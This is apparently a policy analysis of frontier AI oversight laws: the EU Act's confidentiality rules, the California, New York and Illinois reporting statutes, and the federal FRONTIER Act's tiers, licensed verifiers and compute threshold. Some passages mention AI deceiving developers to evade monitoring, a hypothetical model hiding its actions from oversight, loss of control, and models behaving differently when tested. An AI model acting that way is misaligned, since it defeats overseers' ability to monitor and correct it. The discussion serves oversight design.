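The AI Office must keep most of what it receives confidential. *Article 55* extends the Act's confidentiality rules to information, including trade secrets, obtained under the systemic-risk duties, and the Code applies the same rules to what signatories submit. The public therefore does not see the full Model Reports, and developers do not have to publish the incident reports they file.

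The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. The list would show which models the law covers but little about what they can do.

The Code also asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. This leaves them considerable room for judgement. They may also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. After a model's release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent testers free access to it, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. These testers may publish their findings,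 and signatories normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require the AI Office to publish a regular account of what these models can do or how fast they are improving. This is odd, because the Commission needs to follow the state of the art to keep the Act's compute threshold up to date.

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A full Model Report could help a hacker get around a model's safeguards or reveal the developer's training methods to a rival, and companies may write more candidly if they know the AI Office will not publish their reports. These reasons are weaker for combined figures. The AI Office could probably publish the number of incidents of each type, or the range of developers' forecasts without names, and reveal very little about any one company. Because there are only a handful of developers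 at the frontier, it would still have to check that readers could not work out whose figures they were.

### Checking the developers' own tests

A more serious objection is that the AI Office mainly sees what developers choose to measure. The developer runs most of the tests, defines the risk tiers and decides whether its model's risk is acceptable.

The Code deals with part of this. Random samples let officials check whether a score reflects what the model did, and they can ask for more. Signatories must also bring in independent external evaluators, but the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes two exceptions. A company can go without them if its model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. While good evaluators are scarce, the second exception could cover many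 cases, although the company has to justify it to the AI Office. The Act itself does not require outside evaluation, as *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out.

The remaining safeguard is for the AI Office to test models itself, but before August 2026 it had trouble getting access to them. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only public body that had tested Mythos directly. The Commission's spokesman would not say whether the Commission had asked Anthropic for access.

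That criticism has been much weaker since August, when the Commission gained the power to compel access to models. The Commission must still be able to use a model safely, because a leak from a regulator could be as harmful as one from a developer. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on developers' statements alone. Until these are ready, its legal power to inspect models will exceed its practical ability to do so.

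Staffing is part of the same problem. Judging the test methods, results and samples in each Model Report takes expertise, and every leading developer may send updates every six months. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, can hire outside experts for an evaluation, and can consult the scientific panel's 60 members. These experts can help with difficult cases, but the office's own staff still have to read the ordinary reports closely enough to identify those cases.

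### The burden on developers

Companies object that the EU already asks for too much. The law firm Latham & Watkins warns that the Code's extensive requirements may conflict with companies' existing procedures and leave important questions open, such as the criteria for reporting a serious incident. The CSET research centre at Georgetown University says the safety chapter could improve safety because it goes far beyond current industry practice, if enough companies adopt it. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current American state law.

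The drafters let smaller companies file less detailed reports and let developers refer to information they have already sent. Some duties do not apply to models that are no riskier than ones already assessed. The Commission has also published a template for serious incident reports (MLex, 2025), but it does not resolve every doubt about which events count as serious incidents.

The work of complying is easier to justify for some parts of the regime than for others. A developer should already have most of the evaluation results in a Model Report, because it needs them to decide whether to release the model. Sending them to a regulator adds little work. Documents that a company writes only for the AI Office are harder to justify, especially if nobody there has time to read them.

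## Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois require much less of AI developers than the EU does. Their laws give officials no right to test a model and no power to keep one off the market because it is dangerous. But federal monitoring is largely voluntary, so these three laws are the main ones in the United States that require frontier developers to report severe risks.

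The three laws grew out of a dispute in California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter safety bill, and asked a group of academics for advice. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and report harmful incidents, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that outsiders check developers' claims. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, and New York and Illinois then copied most of it.

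All three laws use nearly the same definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Operations used to refine the model later count towards the total. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

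The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The laws do not cover job losses, discrimination or ordinary fraud.

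### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and justify the change.

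SB 53 sets no safety standard. Each company picks its own thresholds and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. This gives lawyers a reason to promise "appropriate" testing, which is hard to break, rather than a particular test before each release. Companies must also justify changes to their frameworks, which helps a little because the public can at least see when a company weakens a promise.

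Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A smaller company's report only has to give basic facts such as the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, the document that developers commonly publish with a new model, is enough if it contains the required information.

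California requires no transparency report for a model that a company uses only internally. It relies instead on the confidential summaries that Kwon and Casper describe. A large developer sends them to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. The summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 does not entitle the office to the assessments themselves or set how often a company must make one.

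Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

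Applying these definitions to the AI break-ins of 2026 shows how narrow they are. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights until somebody was hurt, even if the model were the most capable in the world.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also file reports. The penalty clause names only large developers, but a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it had much revenue. It would have to report incidents but would face no civil penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so.

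### Whistleblowers and the annual reports

SB 53's new whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues over a dismissal has to show that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

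Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must send a monthly update to each person who makes a report, and they must share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

The new section probably does not protect an engineer who notices something alarming while working on a training run, although California's general whistleblower law still covers reports of lawbreaking. The new section also does not protect disclosures to journalists. These limits matter because an employee may be the only source of information about an unreleased model.

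Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries.

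A less noticed provision requires California's Department of Technology to assess recent developments and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. This may be the more informative report, since the department can write it largely from public evidence and has no incidents to disguise.

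### SB 813 and AB 1405

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors but does not have to hire any. Newsom signed two more laws on 9 September 2026 that begin to organise the market for these assessors.

SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must write the criteria for granting it and the procedures for revoking it, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The criteria must address technical expertise and conflicts of interest. A verifier may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but its fee cannot depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but it does not have to publish its findings about any model.

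Developers do not have to use a verifier, but they may want an audit for their own protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents the law as carrying out one of the main recommendations of the governor's expert panel, though the law does so in a weak form. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed a proposed state commission on AI safety and instructions to develop minimum standards, but it still considered a framework specific to California premature.

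AB 1405 is stricter, but only for auditors. The same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits that the law covers, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must meet independence standards, and people can report their misconduct to the agency. Neither law changes what a developer must file under SB 53.

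### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She complained that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

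Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports in California and New York as identical. But New York asks developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, and California omits the words "in detail". The larger differences are in how New York receives the information.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners, and a privately held company must list everyone who holds 5% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something important changes. The requirement amounts to registration rather than licensing, since the Act does not let officials reject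 a statement because they think a model is dangerous.

The filings go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which otherwise supervises banks and insurers. Large developers pay the office's costs in proportionate shares, so it does not depend entirely on the state budget. The office publishes a list of registered developers and can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day. A full year of fines would total $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

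New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. A developer must report within 72 hours of concluding that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that wants to file its internal-use summaries less often than every three months must agree on a schedule with the office. New York's law has no equivalent of California's whistleblower section.

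The office's annual reports, which begin in 2028, must include anonymised incident data, anything else the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes it recommends to the Act. This gives the office enough authority to publish a modest diagnostic, if it hires people who can write one. The office may also consider new reporting or publication requirements, such as for information after an incident. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

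### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the only one of the three laws that requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) points out. Registration and whistleblower protection start on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

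The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have technical expertise in frontier safety or access to people who have it. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read this material on the company's premises and take no copies.

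The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied, where it departed from the rules and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

Suppose a company promises in its framework that, before staff use any new model widely, it will test whether the model can help someone with biological weapons. Under SB 53, Californians can read that promise and a summary of the results. An Illinois auditor can find from the company's records that staff had been using one model for six weeks before anybody ran the test. But a company that ran a poor test on time might still pass the audit, because the auditor checks compliance and does not have to test the model.

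Illinois also requires large developers to make the summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, which would let an agency or a university compare models without copying figures by hand.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds |
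| What do they file? | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | The same, plus registration | The same as in New York, plus a redacted audit report |
| With whom? | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency; the Attorney General also receives incident and audit reports |
| How fast? | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Summaries: normally quarterly | Incidents: 72 hours or 24 hours. Summaries: normally quarterly. Audit: 30 days after the company receives it |
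| What becomes public? | Frameworks, transparency reports, anonymised incident data from 2027 | Frameworks, transparency reports, list of developers, a broader annual report from 2028 | Transparency reports, frameworks and redacted audits from 2028, a broader annual report by 2029 |
| What penalty follows? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for not registering | Civil penalties, with a separate figure for later violations |

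All three states impose financial penalties, which is unsurprising because Illinois borrowed many of its core obligations from California and New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Two incidents and three developers

Anonymised totals work well for road accidents or food poisoning, where there are thousands of cases, but a state may receive very few reports of AI incidents. Suppose three large developers, A, B and C, file with a state, which receives two reports in a year. In March, A's model hid its actions from the company's monitoring while writing code for internal use. In August, B lost control of an AI agent that disrupted a hospital, and a patient was injured. Newspapers covered the hospital incident, but only A and the state office know about the one in March.

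The office's safest option is to publish only that it reviewed two critical safety incidents. That would identify nobody, but a legislator would learn almost nothing from it, not even whether anyone was hurt.

If the office adds that one incident involved loss of control with an injury and the other involved deception, newspaper readers will recognise B in the first. An outsider who assumes that the incidents came from different companies then has a one-in-two chance of guessing the other developer. C, knowing it filed nothing, can conclude that the deceptive model was A's, unless B had both incidents. If the office also mentions that the deception happened during internal coding, and only A is known to use its models that way, outsiders can identify A too. The facts that would help other developers most, such as which safeguard failed and how the model got around it, are also the most likely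 to identify the company.

Comparing the number of incidents from year to year hardly helps. If incidents happened independently at a steady average of three a year, chance alone would produce two or fewer in about 42% of years and four or more in about 35%. A rise from two to four would therefore be weak evidence that AI had become more dangerous, and it could equally result from developers getting better at noticing incidents.

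Adding the three states' totals could count an incident more than once, because a developer that operates nationwide may report it to all three. If each state announces two incidents, the actual number could be anything from two to six, and readers cannot match anonymous cases across states to find out.

A state office could withhold a category of incidents until it had several years of cases, or describe a technical failure in general terms without giving the date. New York has a better option because its office can consider requiring developers to publish information after an incident. Under such a requirement, a developer whose model deceived it would disclose this itself, with sensitive details removed, and the state could use its own report to explain what the incident meant.

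### Are the reports compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. A developer could argue that these laws force it to give opinions about how likely its products are to cause a catastrophe, which is a disputed question.

Two 2024 decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, support this argument. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not require online businesses to assess whether their services would expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court found this even though the assessments were confidential and businesses had to give them only to the state, on request. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court objected to a law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech.

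California's defence would start with *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about commercial services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Companies already report the side effects of drugs and disclose risks to investors. The state can also distinguish the two Ninth Circuit cases, because the laws in those cases put pressure on companies over other people's lawful speech, whereas SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 53 also lets developers choose the thresholds and wording in their frameworks, and many had already been publishing such frameworks voluntarily.

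A legal challenge would probably fail against filings that state only facts, such as a company's name, the date of an incident and a short account of what happened. Frameworks and risk assessments are more vulnerable because they involve judgement, and the assessments of internal use look much like the ones in *NetChoice*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both provide that if a court strikes down one part, the rest survives. The states could therefore keep the incident reports but lose the assessments that might warn of an incident beforehand.

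### The fight over preemption

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Its supporters argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state in effect sets the rules for every other state. They add that AI affects national security, which is a federal responsibility, and that storing sensitive reports in three state offices gives hackers three more targets.

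Defenders of the state laws answer that the feared patchwork has not appeared in this field. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three statutes "substantially harmonized" and says they have effectively set a national standard. Defenders also argue that Congress has offered nothing in their place. When he signed SB 315, Pritzker said Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

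California and New York can each let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, though New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois can do the same for all the duties in its Act, but only if the federal standard includes independent audits.

President Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order he told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel disclosures in breach of the First Amendment, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override state rules.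 As a communications regulator, the commission probably lacks that authority over AI models.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and this one did not deter the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review noted, and Illinois and California passed their new laws the following summer. Congress has not enacted a statute that displaces them. The next attempt may be a federal bill such as the FRONTIER Act, which has preemption clauses. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027, just before the new Congress meets, so its members will be deciding whether to replace reporting systems already in operation.

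## The FRONTIER Act and the question of who is covered

The leading federal bill on frontier AI would give the national government most of the information that California, New York and Illinois collect, and some that they do not. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party.

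The bill began as part of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. That draft would have put CAISI in charge and given it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill gives the work to a new official and does not mention CAISI or the $300 million.

### What the bill requires

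The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This official would receive developers' reports, license private verifiers and write the detailed rules, most of them within 180 days of enactment. The rules would include minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas California lets each company choose its own standards.

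The bill defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Its list of weapons includes cyber weapons, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does. A developer would have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt.

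Three tiers of developer have different duties, and each tier also carries the duties of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new model it deploys; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Published framework; annual audit; registration; summaries of internal-use risk, normally quarterly |
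| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

The public registry would work like New York's but be somewhat stricter. Large developers would renew their disclosure statements every year, and a privately held company would have to name its current owners of 5% or more and those from the previous five years. An unregistered company would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

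For most other violations, the penalty is up to $1 million, and each day of a violation counts separately. Another section lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The public would see the frameworks and redacted versions of the audits and verifiers' reports. The Under Secretary's annual report, due from January 2028, would go to Congress and the president and contain anonymised totals of incidents. With so few developers, these totals would have the same problem as the states' figures. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to describe what AI models can do or how fast they are improving, and it gives the office no right to test a model itself.

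### How a verifier gains and loses its licence

An auditor checks each year whether the company followed its framework, as in Illinois, while a verifier judges whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are good enough.

The bill defines "good enough" to mean that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This test is weaker than it may sound. Suppose a verifier estimates a one in 1,000 chance that a model will cause $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, and a popular model could easily produce benefits worth more than that. If the true chance is one in 100, the expected loss is $1 billion. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

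An organisation that wants a licence must submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan sets out the organisation's benchmarks and methods, how it will keep them up to date and prescribe corrective action, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. To grant the licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

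The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if:

- the plan turns out to be materially misleading, or the verifier departs from it in a way that impairs its work;
- the verifier loses its independence from the industry;
- its methods become obsolete;
- it fails to meet its other duties under the Act;
- models it has verified fail the test of acceptable risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out.

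The last ground gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. It may also tempt them to list every weakness they can think of to protect themselves, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

At least every six months, a verifier reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over a draft that officials have not seen. If a report arrives on 1 March, the developer has until 15 March to tell the verifier what it will do about the recommendations. The verifier then has a week to say whether that is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary its response, including the verifier's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the original report. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

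The bill is less clear about how the verifier is paid. It requires a very large developer to "retain" a verifier, which implies that the developer chooses and pays it. The bill expressly bars any payment to the annual auditor that depends on the result, but it has no such ban for the verifier and leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding. California's SB 813 puts the ban on result-dependent fees in the statute itself, which is safer.

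### Counting to 10^26

All the duties in the bill depend on a model crossing the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that never trained, or started to train, such a model would have no duties, even if it spent $10 billion on AI.

A standard estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is:

**compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Tokens are the pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that the model learns from. For each token, the model does roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

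Take a model with 500 billion parameters.

- With 30 trillion training tokens, it needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations. This is just under the line.
- With 35 trillion tokens, it needs 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26 operations. This is just over it.

The developer crosses the threshold at about 33.3 trillion tokens. Nobody would expect models just above and just below that point to differ much in how dangerous they are, but any numerical threshold, including a speed limit, has this drawback.

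For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate should count only the active ones. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 500 billion at a time therefore needs about as much compute as the one above.

The bill also counts compute used for later refinement, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. The 30-trillion-token model would therefore cross the line if its developer spent slightly more than 10^25 further operations on it, or about 11% of the original run. The definition does not mention compute used to produce training data with another model. A company could use a large model to write excellent training material for a small one that might stay under the line. If the large model was above the line, the company would still be a frontier developer, but it would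 not owe a transparency report for the small model.

### Why a fixed line ages

A compute threshold becomes a worse guide to capability as training methods improve. Suppose that each year better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.25 × 10^25, an eighth as much, in three years. Other developers could then match today's frontier models without being covered by the law.

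Reinforcement learning complicates the count further. The threshold counts every operation equally, but the same amount of compute can improve a model's coding or reasoning much more at one stage of training than at another. Two models with the same total compute may therefore have very different abilities.

Computation done when a model is used does not count toward the threshold. Many models do better on hard problems when they work on them for longer, and a user can run many copies together. A model under the threshold might do something dangerous only when somebody gives it a lot of computation to use, and the developer's training records would not show this.

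The threshold can also become too strict. As chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, including some far behind the frontier, so a rule meant for a handful of leading developers could cover dozens of ordinary ones.

The bill lets the Under Secretary address only this last problem. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending but may not lower them, and must review them every two years, but only to decide whether to raise them. This restriction fits badly with the bill's own criteria, which require the Under Secretary to set each threshold where it best captures the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. Such advances will often be a reason to lower the compute threshold.

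The restriction is defensible because it stops an agency from extending its reach to companies that Congress never chose to regulate, and lets a start-up plan its training runs knowing that the agency cannot lower the threshold to cover it. Congress could lower the threshold itself, but Congress is slow. Obernolte calls the progress of his own AI package "a frustratingly slow process" in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The EU's approach is better suited to a changing technology, because the European Commission can move its threshold in either direction and can designate a single model below it.

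### Regulating companies

The bill's upper tiers depend on a company's revenue and spending, so they partly answer the objection that compute is weak evidence about a particular model. There is a good case for going further and attaching duties mainly to companies.

Much of the danger comes from how a company behaves across all its models. The company decides who can access the weights, whether agents may edit its code without supervision, and how to respond when an employee reports a concern. It could also keep several models below a compute threshold and combine them into a system as capable as a model above it. A threshold based on company spending would be harder to evade, because the company would have to hide billions of dollars from its accountants. A rule based on companies also covers internal use, since it does not depend on a model's release.

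Company size is a poor measure of danger. A small, well-organised team might build a hazardous model cheaply, while a huge company might build only harmless ones. A model's weights can also still exist after the company that trained them is gone, or spread after release. A company might split itself into smaller parts to avoid the rules, though the bill counts affiliates together to prevent this.

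The choice of financial measure matters too. These four hypothetical companies have each trained one model above 10^26 operations and earn steady revenue.

| Company | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Tier under the federal bill | Large developer in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of a leading chatbot | $30 billion | $40 billion | Very large | Yes |
| Retailer with an AI laboratory | $60 billion | $800 million | Lowest | Yes |
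| Start-up with a new product | $300 million | $2 billion | Large | No |
| Laboratory with no product | $0 | $6 billion | Lowest | No |

The federal spending test handles the start-up better than California's revenue test does, and it spares the retailer, whose clothing and furniture sales have nothing to do with AI risk. The laboratory with no product is the worrying case. A company must meet both financial tests to count as a large developer under the bill, so one with billions from investors and no customers would escape the framework, the audit and the registry. If it never deployed a model, it would not have to publish a transparency report either. It would have to report incidents, but officials might not know that it had anything to report. This is close to the situation Barnett fears. Congress could fix the problem by making high spending alone enough to qualify a company as a large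 developer.

### Regulating by capability

The FRONTIER Act assigns duties according to compute and money, although Saxena describes it as assigning them according to what a system can do. A capability trigger would impose a duty once a model could, for instance, break into a well-defended computer network without help. The June 2026 executive order uses such a trigger for its voluntary scheme, with classified tests of hacking ability.

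Legislators care about capability, and a trigger based on it would not become outdated when algorithms improve. It would cover a dangerous model that cost little to train and exempt an expensive model that could do nothing alarming.

But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. A developer outside the law has no duty to run the test and may prefer not to know. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, and a model may behave differently if it recognises the test. A company planning a training run could calculate its compute in advance but could not be sure what the finished model could do.

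These objections count against using capability as the only trigger. They are much weaker if compute or spending determines who must test and report, and the test results determine who takes on heavier duties. The group that must test and report can then be fairly broad, because its members would have little to do unless their results were worrying.

### The argument over private verifiers

One argument for private verifiers is that they could pay market rates for the few people who can judge the safety of a frontier model. AI companies pay these people far more than a government department can. Verifiers could also specialise, and start work sooner than a new federal office with no dedicated funding. They would see much more than California's officials do, because the bill gives them access to a developer's unredacted records, staff and systems.

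OpenAI supports the bill, and Anthropic and Microsoft have proposed similar arrangements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Support from the companies that verifiers would examine makes the bill easier to pass, but it may also mean that the companies expect the verifiers to be lenient.

The obvious weakness is that the developer chooses its own examiner. There may be only five or six very large developers, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income. A developer could get a lenient verifier without offering a bribe, by picking the candidate whose published methods looked least demanding. The main protection is the licence, because a lenient verifier could lose it and, with it, its whole business. But the Under Secretary would usually learn that a verifier had been lenient only after something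 went wrong.

The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, perhaps nobody would insure a verifier against a billion-dollar claim. But the bill goes further than the insurance problem requires, because it removes the threat of lawsuits even for gross carelessness.

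In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, a column for accountants, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but objects that it lacks truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill requires companies to keep verifiers' reports and supporting material for five years, but it does not require them to record safety decisions when they make them, so a verifier might have to rely on explanations that staff wrote months later.

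Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told an interviewer in September that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Under the July bill, a verifier recommends corrective action and can refer violations to prosecutors, but it cannot issue orders. A paper Bogen co-wrote also warns that such schemes may create "regulatory moats", meaning rules that established companies can afford and newcomers cannot. That danger is smaller under the bill because only companies with billions in revenue must hire a verifier.

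The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute favours going further, with compulsory audits for every frontier developer, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). This would extend coverage to laboratories with no product, but it would also require many more auditors.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, has proposed an alternative in which the government assigns verifiers to developers. This would remove the main reason for a verifier to please its client, especially if developers paid a fixed fee to the government and the government paid the verifiers. However, developers would lose some freedom to choose the firm that best understood their technology.

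A more serious objection is that officials could use assignments to reward or punish companies. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk, would have had reason to worry about whom the administration sent. Drawing at random from the qualified verifiers, with regular rotation, would reduce this risk. A random draw would help little if only two firms held licences, so under either system it would matter that the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report annually on the verification market. Random assignment looks like the better arrangement, because it removes a conflict of interest that licensing can only discourage.

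### The November revision

The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The clause is narrower than the one in the June draft, which would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered that draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful overall. Trahan's office says the consumer group Public Knowledge came to support the bill after the sponsors narrowed the clause.

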